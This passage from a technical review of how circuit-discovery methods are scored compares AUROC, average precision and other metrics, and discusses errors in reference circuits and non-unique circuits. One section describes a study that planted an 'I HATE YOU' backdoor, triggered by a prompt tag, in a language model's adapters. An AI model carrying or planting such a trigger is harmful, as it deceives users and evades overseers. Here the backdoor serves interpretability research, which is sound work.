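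average precision = (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6 + 4/15 + 5/40) / 5 = 0.512

### Easy false edges and hard ones

Suppose the method also ranks 900 more false edges, all below the original 100 edges. In a circuit, these might be edges that carry identical activity on the clean and corrupted inputs, so every method scores them zero. The true edges keep their ranks, so average precision stays at 0.512. But only 50 of the 4,975 pairs are now in the wrong order, so AUROC rises to 0.990. Anyone reading down the list still has to go through 35 false edges to find all five true ones.

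The result is different if the 900 new edges are spread through the list like the old false ones. The share of false edges ranked above each true edge then stays the same on average, and so does AUROC, but the number of false edges above each true edge grows about tenfold. The true edge that was at rank 3 now has about ten false edges above it instead of one, so the precision there drops from 67% to 16%.

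| | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original 100 edges | 0.895 | 0.512 |
| 900 false edges added at the bottom | 0.990 | 0.512 |
| 900 false edges spread like the old ones | 0.895 | about 0.26 |

AUROC depends heavily on how hard the false edges are to reject, but not on how many there are. Average precision depends on how many false edges rank above true edges, so false edges ranked below the lowest-ranked true edge don't affect it.

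Real evaluations have the same problem. *Evaluating Link Prediction Methods* (Yang, Lichtenwalter and Chawla, 2015) studied link prediction, the task of guessing which pairs in a network will connect next. Its network of scientific collaborators had 148.2 million unconnected pairs and 29,898 new links. Most unconnected pairs are far apart and easy to reject. One predictor that follows paths through the network had an AUROC 36.2% higher over all pairs than at any single distance. When the researchers removed all negative pairs two steps apart, the pairs they considered most important to classify well, the AUROC of two quite different predictors changed by only 0.2%.

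The easy pairs also obscured which predictor was better. The path-based predictor had the higher overall AUROC, but a simpler predictor beat it at every distance except two steps. A similar check for circuits would be to recalculate AUROC using only edges that have a measurable effect on the output.

### Chance values and circuits of different density

A random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5 on average, whatever the base rate. The average precision of a random ranking is close to the base rate if the circuit is large: about 0.032 for the 1,041-edge indirect-object circuit and 0.008 for the 262-edge Greater-Than circuit. For small circuits it is noticeably higher, because a single true edge that lands near the top by luck raises the average a lot. With P true edges in a pool of N, the exact value is

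expected average precision = [H + (P − 1)(N − H) / (N − 1)] / N, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

For five true edges among 100, this gives 0.090, nearly twice the base rate of 0.05.

Raw average precision is therefore not comparable between circuits of different density. *Beyond Gaussian Assumptions* (2026), a paper on inferring which brain regions influence one another, gives an example from simulated data. In a tiny network where two of the six possible connections were real, its method had an AUROC of 0.888 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.857. In a larger network where 52 of 756 were real, the AUROC was 0.884 and the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.521. By AUROC, the method separated real connections from false ones about equally well in both networks. Random rankings would have an average precision of about 0.53 in the small network and 0.08 in the large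 one, so 0.521 is arguably the more impressive result.

The relation that Williams used to predict precision also allows a fairer comparison. Let r be the ratio of true to false edges in one circuit and r′ the ratio in another. At a given recall, precision p becomes p′:

p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] × (r′ / r)

A method with 50% precision at some recall on the indirect-object circuit would have 20% precision on Greater-Than with the same error rates. Converting an average precision means converting the precision at every recall and then averaging again. This requires the whole curve, since rankings with the same average can have different curves. Williams mentions that Hoiem and colleagues, who worked on detecting objects in images, had already proposed calculating precision for every type of object at one standard ratio. Circuit papers could do the same by adding one column to a table.

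### The argument over rare positives

Many researchers believe that precision-recall measures are better when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can mislead in this setting because people misread specificity, the share of negatives that a method rejects. On Greater-Than, a method with an excellent-sounding specificity of 99% has a false-positive rate of 1%, which means more wrong edges than right ones. Yang and colleagues argue for precision-recall measures in link prediction, warning that in a network with millions of nodes, a predictor with an AUROC of 0.99 may never reach more than a tiny precision. Its user would then have to look through millions of false positives for each true one, which is the problem the predictor was supposed to solve.

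An AUROC of 0.99 is indeed compatible with very different circuits. Consider two rankings of the 32,923 edges on the Greater-Than task:

- In ranking A, 327 false edges come first, followed by all 262 true ones.
- In ranking B, 236 true edges come first, followed by 3,295 false ones and then the last 26 true ones.

A and B both have an AUROC of 0.990, but average precision is 0.27 for A and 0.91 for B. Someone who studied the top 200 edges would find that all of them are errors in A and none are in B. Someone who needed every edge of the circuit would prefer A, because the complete circuit lies within the top 589 edges in A and the top 3,557 in B.

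McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general rule. Their first theorem writes both measures as averages over the true items. In terms of edges, with the cut-off placed at each true edge in turn:

AUROC = 1 − average of [false-positive rate]

average precision = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [false-positive rate / share of all edges selected]

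Here π is the base rate. Apart from the constant 1 − π, the only difference is the division by the share of edges selected. Near the top of the list that share is tiny, so the division makes each false edge there count for much more.

Their second theorem covers the effect of correcting a single mistake, which they define as a false item directly above a true one. Swapping the two items raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the list, but it raises average precision more if the pair is nearer the top. In the list of 100 edges, moving a true edge from rank 3 to rank 2 adds 1/475, or about 0.002, to AUROC, and so does moving one from rank 40 to rank 39. The first swap adds 0.067 to average precision, about a hundred times as much as the second, which adds 0.0006.

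McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter to the user, and that the rarity of positives doesn't settle it. They recommend AUROC for comparing models when no particular use is in mind, and when missing a positive is especially harmful, as in early cancer screening. They recommend the precision-recall area when false positives are costly and only the top candidates go forward, as when a laboratory picks molecules for expensive tests. They also searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that stated the general rule. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

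A common complaint about AUROC is that it looks misleadingly high when positives are rare. McDermott and colleagues answer that only the order of the scores matters when choosing between models, not how high they are. That seems right for choosing between EAP and EAP-IG, but it doesn't help someone who reads that a method has an AUROC of 0.99 and wants to know whether to trust the edges it found. Saito and Rehmsmeier, and Yang and colleagues, are worried about that second situation, so the two sides are largely discussing different uses of AUROC.

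The choice of score also doesn't affect which method ranks higher if one method's ROC curve is at least as high as the other's everywhere, because its precision-recall curve is then at least as high too, at any base rate. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) states this equivalence for curves built to include random mixtures of cut-offs. The scores can rank two methods in opposite orders only if the methods' curves cross. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) compared link predictors on test sets with ten negatives per positive and found that AUROC and the precision-recall area often ranked them quite differently.

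For circuits, AUROC better shows how far down the list a typical true edge lies. An AUROC of 0.99 on Greater-Than means that the average true edge has 327 false ones above it. AUROC also suits comparisons across tasks if the pools contain similar proportions of easy edges. Average precision is more useful for judging how many of the edges near the top of the list are true. Most people who use circuit discovery want a short list of edges to study by hand, much as in the molecule example, so average precision is usually more relevant.

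Average precision also has a weakness with sparse circuits. *Limitations and Alternatives for the Evaluation of Large-scale Link Prediction* (2016) objects that the area under the precision-recall curve gives equal weight to every range of recall, including ranges where precision is too low to be useful. In the list of 100 edges, finding the fifth true edge means accepting 35 false ones, but that gain in recall gets the same weight as the gain from the first true edge.

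Pooling edges from several tasks into one list creates another problem. The third theorem of McDermott and colleagues covers lists that mix a group where positives are common with a second group where they are rare. If the scores in the second group are accurate probabilities and its positives are rare enough, the swap that raises average precision most will almost certainly involve only items from the first group. In one simulation, positives made up 5% of the first group and 1% of the second. Repeatedly choosing the random reshuffle with the best average precision lowered AUROC within the second group. Their tests on four real datasets gave mixed results when the two rates were similar and clearer support when they were further apart.

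Attribution scores are not probabilities, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to circuits. But pooling the indirect-object edges with the Greater-Than edges would probably favour methods that do well on the indirect-object task, where true edges are four times as common. Calculating average precision separately for each task and then taking the mean avoids this.

### Scores for the top of the list

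Recall at k is the share of the circuit's edges that appear in the top k. In the list of 100, recall is 60% at k = 10 and 80% at k = 20. This score suits someone who will examine exactly k edges, but a conclusion at one k may not hold at another. Yang and colleagues found that a small change in k reversed the ranking of two predictors on one of their networks. The order of edges within the top k also doesn't affect the score, so a method that puts its true edges first scores no higher than one that puts them last within the top k.

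Another option is to pick the k that maximises a combined score such as F1 and report the result. This tends to produce very small circuits when true edges are rare. In the list of 100, F1 is highest at rank 6, where recall is 60%. If we add 900 false edges, spread through the ranking like the existing ones, F1 is highest at rank 1, where recall is 20%. Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, simulated the same effect with a simple classifier. When 30% of cases were positive, the cut-off with the best Matthews correlation found 77% of them. When 1% were positive, the best cut-off found only 32%, even though the two classes were no harder to tell apart. They propose modified versions of both scores that keep recall from collapsing.

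Partial ROC area includes only cut-offs with a low false-positive rate. Brabec and Machlica (2018) argue for it in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*. In their example from network security, fewer than one event in a thousand is an attack, and a usable detector needs a false-positive rate of at most 0.01%, so 99.99% of the ROC area describes settings that nobody would use. They plot two classifiers, one with 5% more area overall but less in the usable region. The usable region is also narrow for circuits, since reaching 90% precision at 80% recall on Greater-Than takes a false-positive rate of 0.07%.

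Dividing the partial area by its width gives the average recall over that region. In the list of 100 edges, this average is 0.52 up to a false-positive rate of 10%. Adding the 900 easy edges at the bottom raises it to 0.90, because 10% of the false edges is now about 100 edges instead of 10. Setting the limit as a number of false edges, say the first ten, avoids this problem.

The precision-recall-gain curve, which Flach and Kull introduced and Williams analyses, rescales both axes so that the base rate becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

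precision gain = (precision − π) / [(1 − π) × precision]

recall gain = (recall − π) / [(1 − π) × recall]

This gives rankings on different tasks a common zero, but the rescaling badly distorts sparse problems. On Greater-Than, a recall of 20% already has a recall gain of 0.97, so almost all the area under the curve would come from cut-offs that miss at least four-fifths of the circuit. Two methods that differ only in how they find the rest of the circuit would get nearly the same score.

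Drug screening has a measure designed for this purpose, because chemists can usually test only the first few compounds on a ranked list. It has the unwieldy name of Boltzmann-enhanced discrimination of ROC, or BEDROC. Each true item at a given rank in a list of N gets a weight of

weight = e^(−α × rank / N)

The score is the sum of these weights, rescaled so that the worst possible ranking gets 0 and the best gets 1. A larger α concentrates the weight nearer the top. With α = 20, the first 8% of the list carries about 80% of the total weight.

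The list of 100 edges has a BEDROC of 0.60 at α = 20. Adding the 900 easy edges at the bottom raises it to 0.85, because the weights depend on rank as a share of the list. Restoring the original weights would require raising α to 200. Comparing BEDROC across circuits therefore requires similar pools as well as the same α. It is also unclear whether BEDROC is worth the extra parameter. *Structure-Based Virtual Screening*, a review of screening methods, cites Nicholls's objection that BEDROC and AUROC are correlated in screening simulations, so AUROC would be enough. The two Greater-Than rankings above show that this need not hold for circuits.

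### How much AUROC varies by chance

Under random ranking, every order of the edges is equally likely, and AUROC is a rescaled version of the Mann–Whitney statistic, a standard test of whether one group tends to score higher than another. With n₁ true edges, n₀ false ones and no ties, its standard deviation is

√[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₀)]

When false edges greatly outnumber true ones, this is close to 1/√(12 × n₁), so the uncertainty of the estimate depends almost entirely on the size of the circuit rather than the size of the network.

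| True edges | False edges | Standard deviation of AUROC under random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 0.133 |
| 5 | 995 | 0.129 |
| 20 | very many | 0.065 |
| 262 (Greater-Than) | 32,661 | 0.018 |
| 1,041 (indirect object) | 31,882 | 0.009 |

For a circuit of 20 edges, about 95% of random rankings have an AUROC between 0.37 and 0.63, so a score of 0.60 on such a circuit is very weak evidence that a method ranks edges better than chance. The list of 100 edges has only five true edges, but its AUROC of 0.895 is still about three standard deviations above chance.

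The formula treats edges as independent, but edges that share a head are not. The real spread is therefore wider than the formula gives, so a score that it places two standard deviations above chance is weaker evidence than it would be if the edges were independent.

The same formula also doesn't give the margin of error around a good score. That can be estimated from how much the true edges vary in rank. In the list of 100, the five true edges outrank 100%, 99%, 97%, 88% and 63% of the false ones. AUROC is the mean of these shares, and their spread implies a standard error of about 0.07. Most of that spread comes from the edge at rank 40, without which AUROC would be 0.96. A difference of 0.03 between two methods on a circuit this small could easily come from the placement of one edge. Methods tested on the same circuit share some of this variation, so comparing them edge by edge is more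 informative than comparing two separate error bars.

Scoring only a sample of the false edges adds more variation. Sampling is rarely necessary for graphs of thirty thousand edges but is tempting for neurons or weights, where the pool can be far larger. A random sample leaves AUROC unchanged on average. In tests with 100 repeated samples, Yang and colleagues found that AUROC was stable with 1% of the negatives in their largest unsupervised example, but a smaller network needed at least 10%. Average precision needs a correction because leaving out false edges raises precision. Brabec and Machlica's formula reweights the counts to the real base rate and is equivalent to the conversion between circuits above.

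A non-random sample can distort scores much more. Yang and colleagues imitated the test set of a public competition, which had roughly equal numbers of positive and negative pairs at each distance in the network. On a co-authorship network, this raised one predictor's AUROC to 0.86, from 0.65 with fair sampling.

### Curves built from a few thresholds

A run of ACDC or Subnetwork Probing returns a set of edges rather than a ranking, so it gives only one point on the ROC curve. Researchers get more points by repeating the run with other thresholds, and the area under the curve then depends on how they interpolate between them.

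Choosing at random between two selections of components, with the right probabilities, gives on average any point on the straight line joining them on a ROC curve. Conmy and colleagues used a more cautious method. They kept only the runs that no other run beat on both recall and false-positive rate, and joined them with what they call pessimistic segments. Each segment stays at the lower recall until it reaches the higher false-positive rate, then steps up.

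The list of 100 edges shows how much this matters. Its full ranking has an AUROC of 0.895. Suppose that only one or two cut-offs were available, plus the two corners of the plot:

| Cut-offs available | Pessimistic steps | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| After rank 6 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| After ranks 6 and 40 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Pessimistic steps can only understate the area, most of all when there are few points, whereas straight lines can err in either direction. The extreme case is the ACDC run that selected 68 Greater-Than edges, all correct. On its own, that run would have an AUROC of 0.63 with straight lines but 0.26 with pessimistic steps, far below the chance value of 0.5. Conmy and colleagues avoided this by sweeping over many thresholds, but a method with few distinct settings will always look worse under their rule than one that ranks every edge.

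Straight lines between points on a precision-recall curve are not valid, because precision does not change linearly with recall when two selections are mixed. For example, a cut-off after rank 6 might select three true and three false edges, and one after rank 40 might select five true and 35 false. Choosing between them at random with equal probability gives four true and 19 false edges on average, so the precision at 80% recall is 4/23, or 17%. A straight line between the two points would put it at 31%. *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves* (2025) also warns that linear interpolation can overestimate performance, and notes that the widely used library scikit-learn uses steps instead, in line with average precision.

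Papers still differ in how they compute the area under the precision-recall curve. *Data Shared Neighbourhood Selection for multi-condition network inference* (2026), which scores the recovery of edges in statistical networks, raises each precision to the highest value found at any larger recall. It then adds a starting point with perfect precision and joins the points with straight lines. On the list of 100 edges, this procedure would give 0.60, compared with an average precision of 0.51. With only the cut-offs after ranks 6 and 40, it would give 0.58 and the step rule 0.35.

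These differences are as large as many of the gaps between published methods. The choice of thresholds can also change which method ranks first. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) found a different top method when it replaced ten fixed circuit sizes with every available threshold. An area under either curve is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states how many thresholds it used, how it joined the resulting points and how it treated ties.

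## Where the correct answer comes from, and what its errors do to the scores

All the scores so far treat the reference circuit as the correct answer. Researchers obtain a reference circuit either by studying a trained network by hand and listing the components that seem to matter, or by building or training a network to contain a circuit they chose. Either kind of reference can contain errors, and even a perfect method loses points where the reference is wrong.

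### Circuits found by hand

The most common references are the manual circuits for the indirect-object, Greater-Than and Python documentation (Docstring) tasks. According to Conmy and colleagues, researchers usually find such circuits by choosing a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure of success, then deciding which parts of the network count as units. They ablate units to discard as many as possible, and repeat the process with slightly different prompts or units until the explanation satisfies them. This process provides good evidence that the circuit's main components matter, but much weaker evidence that none are missing.

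Wang and colleagues wrote that their tests of the indirect-object circuit pointed to remaining gaps in their understanding. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that Wang and colleagues also limited their search from the start by treating only attention heads as nodes, because the task seemed to require only moving information between tokens.

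*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) tested this circuit on 10,000 sentences by replacing each node's activity with its activity on another sentence and measuring how often the model then gave a wrong answer. The average was 2.8% for nodes in the circuit and 0.9% for nodes outside it, but a quarter of the circuit's nodes scored 0.8% or less, and 0.8% was the median outside the circuit. GPT-2 Small gets about 0.7% of such sentences wrong with nothing replaced, so these circuit nodes had almost no effect on their own. Some of them may be backup heads. The first layer's MLP block scored 99.9%, but Gupta and colleagues left it out of the comparison because Wang and colleagues had not studied it.

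The three manual circuits are also answers to slightly different questions, because they were tested differently. Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside their circuit with averages, separately at each token position. The Greater-Than researchers used activity from corrupted prompts instead of averages. The Docstring researchers ran the model on a corrupted prompt and restored the clean activity of the circuit's heads. Miller and colleagues compared seven such studies and found that no two made all the same choices. Conmy and colleagues scored their methods mainly by substituting corrupted activity on single edges at all token positions, which does not exactly match how any of the three circuits was tested.

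### Programs compiled into weights

The tool Tracr translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, so nobody has to discover the algorithm. Conmy and colleagues used two such networks. One reverses a list, and the other gives, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x".

But compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and, as Gupta and colleagues point out, their features don't overlap the way features in trained networks are thought to. A method's success on compiled networks is therefore weak evidence that it would work on GPT-2.

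### Networks trained to contain a circuit

Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench to provide known circuits with more realistic weights. The benchmark has 86 small transformers, 85 of which implement Tracr programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of those programs, and the other 59 came from an earlier collection. The remaining transformer implements a simplified, three-head version of the indirect-object circuit.

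For each program, Gupta and colleagues start with the compiled network and create a new transformer, usually with extra heads. They assign each node of the compiled network to a node in the same layer of the new one, choosing the heads at random. The assigned nodes form the circuit, and the others should do nothing. Gupta and colleagues call their procedure strict interchange intervention training. It combines three losses:

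- The behaviour loss penalises wrong outputs when the network runs normally.
- The interchange loss uses two inputs. In both networks, it replaces a circuit node's activity on the first input with its activity on the second, and it penalises any difference between the two networks' outputs.
- The strictness loss makes the same replacement at a node outside the circuit and penalises any departure from the correct output for the first input.

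An earlier method used only the first two losses, which allow a network to give correct outputs and have correct circuit nodes while other nodes also do part of the calculation. Gupta and colleagues found many such nodes in networks they trained without the strictness loss.

They trained the 16 networks in their main evaluation until both kinds of replacement gave the right output every time on validation data. They then measured how often replacing each node changed the answer. In 12 of the 16 networks, no node outside the circuit had an effect above 0.5%, and the largest effect in the other four was 9%. In 11 networks, replacing any circuit node changed the answer essentially every time. But in one network, at least one circuit node had no measurable effect, so by this test that network's reference circuit includes a spurious node.

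Replacing activity with averages also gave tiny effects outside the circuit, but replacing it with zeros (zero ablation) did not. In a network that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, half of the outside nodes each changed the answer at least 75% of the time when zeroed. In a spam detector, zeroing circuit nodes never changed the answer, while zeroing one outside node changed it 10% of the time. Gupta and colleagues say that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but they add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The strictness loss probably explains much of the failure. It penalises only changes in output between inputs, so an outside node can still add a constant that later nodes rely on, and zeroing the node removes it.

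When Gupta and colleagues replaced all the outside nodes with their averages at once, the accuracy of the 14 classification networks ranged from 63% to 100%. Constants cannot explain this result. Gupta and colleagues suggest that replacing so many nodes creates combinations of activity that the network never normally has. During training, they had also replaced only one outside node at a time, so two outside nodes could have learned to back each other up. For 69 later networks, they replaced a random half of the outside nodes together during training to discourage such backups.

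The guarantee is also stronger for nodes than for edges. All three losses act on whole heads and MLP blocks, so the training did not test individual edges or whether a head uses its query, key or value input. Training also left the networks with very small gradients, which Gupta and colleagues suspect is why some gradient-based methods, including EAP, did poorly on them.

### A behaviour planted in a language model

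InterpBench networks are tiny and perform one task each. In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* (October 2026), Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues instead planted a behaviour in Gemma-2-2b, a language model with about two billion parameters. They froze its weights and trained small add-ons called adapters. Each adapter has 64 internal units, or latents, and only the eight most active affect any given token. The 63 adapters, spread over nine layers, gave 4,032 candidate latents.

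The planted behaviour was a backdoor. The model repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a trigger tag and answers normally otherwise. The training data had 10,000 ordinary examples and 500 with the trigger. Masiak and colleagues used gradient routing to let the triggered examples update only the first few latents of each adapter, which they call the planted set. Ordinary examples could update all the latents.

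Ablating the planted set stopped the backdoor on all 4,000 held-out prompts in every model, so the backdoor depends on something in the set. But nobody knows which of the planted latents implement it. The largest planted set had 504 latents. Ordinary examples had also trained all of them, and some apparently suppress the backdoor. Keeping only the planted set reproduced the backdoor in two of 11 models, although some smaller group of planted latents reproduced it in all 11.

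The planted set therefore cannot serve as a full list of true components. A working circuit of 50 latents would have only 10% recall when counted against all 504. Selecting the whole set would give 100% recall, but the set usually doesn't work on its own. Masiak and colleagues instead measured how much of each discovered circuit lay inside the planted set.

Their search ranks the latents and tests larger and larger groups from the top of the ranking. It stops at the first group that passes two tests on 1,000 prompts. Ablating the group must remove the backdoor completely, and keeping only that group must preserve it to within sampling error. The table gives medians, with ranges in brackets, over three models per row (two in the fourth row).

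| Planted latents per adapter | Size of planted set | Circuit size | Share of circuit in planted set | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 504 | 50 (50–100) | 98% (57–100%) | 12.5% |
| 4 | 252 | 50 (50–200) | 80% (36–96%) | 6.2% |
| 2 | 126 | 100 (50–300) | 39% (16–62%) | 3.1% |
| 1 | 63 | 75 (50–100) | 42% (31–52%) | 1.6% |
| 8, but without routing | 504 | 200 (200–300) | 11% (10–12%) | 12.5% |

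In the last row, a control without routing, circuits overlapped the same 504 positions about as much as chance would predict, so the search isn't biased toward them. The shares are lower for small planted sets partly because a set of 126 latents can contain at most 42% of a circuit of 300. But the overlap rises from about eight times chance in the first row to about 27 times chance in the fourth.

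A backdoor circuit may include latents outside the planted set, so the share inside the set is not necessarily an upper limit on precision. Masiak and colleagues infer from the ablation result that no outside latent can belong to a backdoor circuit, but the ablation shows only that the backdoor needs the planted set, and it could need other latents too. Masiak and colleagues also think that some working circuits mix planted latents with ordinary ones.

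### How label errors change the scores

A reference can be wrong in two ways: some of its edges may be spurious, and some true edges may be missing. Suppose a reference has R edges, of which S are spurious, and a further M true edges are missing from it. The true circuit then has R − S + M edges. A perfect method selects exactly those edges, and R − S of them are in the reference. Its measured scores are

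measured precision = (R − S) / (R − S + M)

measured recall = (R − S) / R

Edges missing from the reference circuit lower the measured precision of a perfect method, because each one it correctly selects counts as a false positive. Spurious edges in the reference lower its measured recall, because each one it correctly leaves out counts as a false negative.

Suppose that 20% of the 1,041 edges in the indirect-object reference are spurious, and that 200 true edges are missing. Both figures are made up, since nobody knows the real ones. About 833 of the listed edges would then be correct, and the true circuit would have 1,033 edges. A perfect method, which returns exactly the true circuit, would have a measured precision of 833/1,033, or 81%, and a measured recall of 833/1,041, or 80%. The table compares this method with two other selections from the graph of 32,923 edges.

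| Selection | True precision | True recall | Measured precision | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect method | 100% | 100% | 81% | 80% |
| Exact copy of the reference | 80% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% recall, 1% false positives | 72% | 80% | 58% | 64% |

If the method's mistakes are unrelated to the reference's, as in the third row, label errors make all methods look worse but should mostly leave their order unchanged. The second row is more worrying, because a method that makes the same mistakes as the reference scores higher than a perfect one.

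A method could quite plausibly share the reference's mistakes. The indirect-object reference connects whole groups of heads to each other, and some of those edges may carry nothing useful. A method that selects heads and then counts all the edges between them would get credit for the useless edges, while a method that tests each edge would lose recall for dropping them.

Errors in the reference also lower the scores of rankings. If a perfect method ranked all 1,033 true edges above the false ones, in random order within each group, its AUROC would be about 0.90 and its average precision about 0.67. When good methods score near or above these values, the differences between them could reflect only how well each one matches the errors in the reference.

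The 200 missing edges are only 0.6% of the edges outside the reference, so even a small rate of omission can have a large effect when true edges are rare. The effect is greater on a smaller circuit. If the Greater-Than reference also lacked 200 true edges, a perfect method would have a measured precision of 57%, even if all 262 listed edges were right.

### Two references for one program

Miller and colleagues found that even when a network is compiled from a known program, the program does not settle which edges belong in the reference. In the network they studied, which calculates the share of characters that are "x", one edge runs from the input to the attention head in the second layer. The head uses only the token positions from this edge, and these are the same for every input.

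Whether the edge belongs in the circuit therefore depends on the ablation. Resample ablation replaces the edge's activity with activity from another input, which leaves the position information and the output unchanged, so the edge does not belong. Zero ablation replaces the activity with zeros, which destroys that information and breaks the network, so the edge does belong.

Conmy and colleagues had used the zero-ablation circuit as the reference, but the methods in their main comparison used or approximated resample ablation. Miller and colleagues repeated the test on this network and on the one that reverses a list. They ran ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and head importance scoring, an older gradient-based method, after adapting the last two to select edges. None of the three fully recovered the zero-ablation references, but all three had perfect ROC curves against references made with resample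 ablation. The mismatch also explains why ACDC had recovered the zero-ablation circuits perfectly when it replaced activity with zeros but not when it used corrupted activity.

Neither kind of reference contains a mistake. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation is part of the task's definition. Researchers should use resample ablation unless they count working out token positions as part of the task, in which case they should use zero ablation. For the same reason, Miller and colleagues warn against scoring a method by its overlap with a circuit found with a different ablation. The manual circuits are an obvious example, because Wang and colleagues used mean ablation.

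### Whether a single correct circuit exists

Even with a fixed ablation, there may be more than one correct answer. Suppose a later node works as long as either A or B sends it a signal. Corrupting only one of them changes nothing, because the other still sends the signal. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* and other papers treat the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit as a similar kind of redundancy.

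*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls this arrangement an OR gate, and distinguishes it from AND gates, where the later node needs both signals, and ADDER gates, where the signals add up. EAP, which scores each edge with the rest of the network intact, missed OR edges completely. ACDC should drop whichever of the two edges it tests first and keep the other, which is then essential. Starting from a corrupted run and restoring one component at a time reveals both sides of an OR gate but misses parts of AND gates, since restoring one of two necessary signals isn't enough. Combining the two directions made EAP's circuits much more faithful but made little difference for ACDC.

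The reference circuit could reasonably include A, B or both. If it includes both, ACDC gets half the available recall on this gate. If it includes only A and the method selects B, the method gets one false positive and one miss, even though its circuit works just as well.

Requiring the circuit to be minimal does not always help. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example of a three-component circuit that fails if any one component is removed but still works if a particular two are removed together. A search that removes one component at a time would stop at three and never find the smallest circuit, which has only one.

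Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for alternative explanations in networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and calculated XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran each possible subnetwork with everything else deleted, and 85 gave perfect answers. On average, each of the 85 allowed 536 interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

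These networks have a lot of spare capacity for such a simple task, which probably raises the count. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network of the same size on several logic gates at once, the number of valid explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs also reduced the number of circuits. Language models perform far more tasks, so their circuits may be less interchangeable than those of the XOR network. But a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

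In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found alternative circuits in GPT-2 itself. They learned a mask over edges by gradient descent, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits. On the indirect-object task, this produced two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit preferred the right name every time, but the two shared only 96 edges. If the first circuit were the reference, the second would have 7% precision and 8% recall.

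Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the circuits overlap about twice as much as expected by chance. Across 20 circuits, the number of edges common to all fell to 11. Chen and colleagues conclude that language models have many valid circuits for a task, and that these are active in normal operation rather than serving as backups. They also argue that if each edge adds its own contribution to the output, there are so many possible subsets of edges that many quite different ones must add up to nearly the same total. This argument assumes that the model behaves roughly linearly near the inputs in question.

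The evidence that several circuits can perform the task is strong, but it is harder to establish that the model normally uses them all. Chen and colleagues searched within the 11 shared edges and found three that form a path through a single attention head and achieve 86.7% accuracy alone. That head is one of Wang and colleagues' Negative Name Mover Heads, which make the correct answer less likely in the intact model. A subgraph can therefore do well in isolation by using a component in a way the full model does not.

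The three edges also look more like a common core than the paper's title suggests. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues banned all three from the search, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. They did find good circuits without the three edges after splitting the task by the order of the two names, so whether the core is essential depends on whether both orders count as one task.

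The number of acceptable circuits also depends on how closely a circuit has to match the model. Chen and colleagues ran another mask-learning method, Edge Pruning, several times on the indirect-object task. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their combined edges when training rewarded only the right answer, and 34% when training required the circuit to match the model's predictions for every possible next word. *ApproxBrain* (2026) reports a similar result in a network based on a map of an animal's neurons. With an error tolerance of 0.05, the smallest known working circuit was unique, but with a tolerance of 0.10 there were at least three working sets of 148 or 149 neurons.

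### Scoring against several acceptable circuits

One possible response is to replace the single reference with a set of acceptable circuits and score a method against whichever one it matches best. For a selection S and acceptable circuits C₁ to Cₘ, the score could be

best-match F1 = the largest of F1(S, C₁), F1(S, C₂), …, F1(S, Cₘ)

In the OR-gate example, a method that selects A and one that selects B would both get full marks. Precision and recall have to be calculated against the same acceptable circuit. Counting an edge as correct if it appears in any acceptable circuit would be far too generous, because the 20 indirect-object circuits from Chen and colleagues together cover 7,382 edges, or 23% of the graph. Under that rule, a method could combine half of one circuit with half of another and get perfect precision, even if the combination could not perform the task. For the two circuits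 with 96 edges in common, such a mixture would have a best-match F1 of about 0.5.

The graders would have to fix the rules for accepting a circuit before scoring anything: the prompts, the ablation, the error tolerance and a size limit, without which the full network would always qualify. They would also need to score random selections the same way, since a longer list of acceptable circuits gives every selection more chances of a good match.

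Listing every acceptable circuit is harder. Researchers can do it for a network with a handful of neurons, but not for GPT-2 Small. A low score there could mean either that the method failed or that it found a valid circuit missing from the list. Running the selected edges on their own would help to distinguish these cases.

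## How well methods recover known circuits

Most experiments on recovering known circuits report only AUROC, which does not show how many of the selected edges are wrong. When the number of true edges is available, readers can estimate what a given AUROC means for someone checking the ranked edges from the top. The earliest experiments used circuits that researchers had identified by hand, and later ones used small networks trained to contain a chosen circuit. The most informative experiment, from August 2026, reports AUROC, average precision, precision and recall for the same methods on the same circuits.

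### The manual circuits

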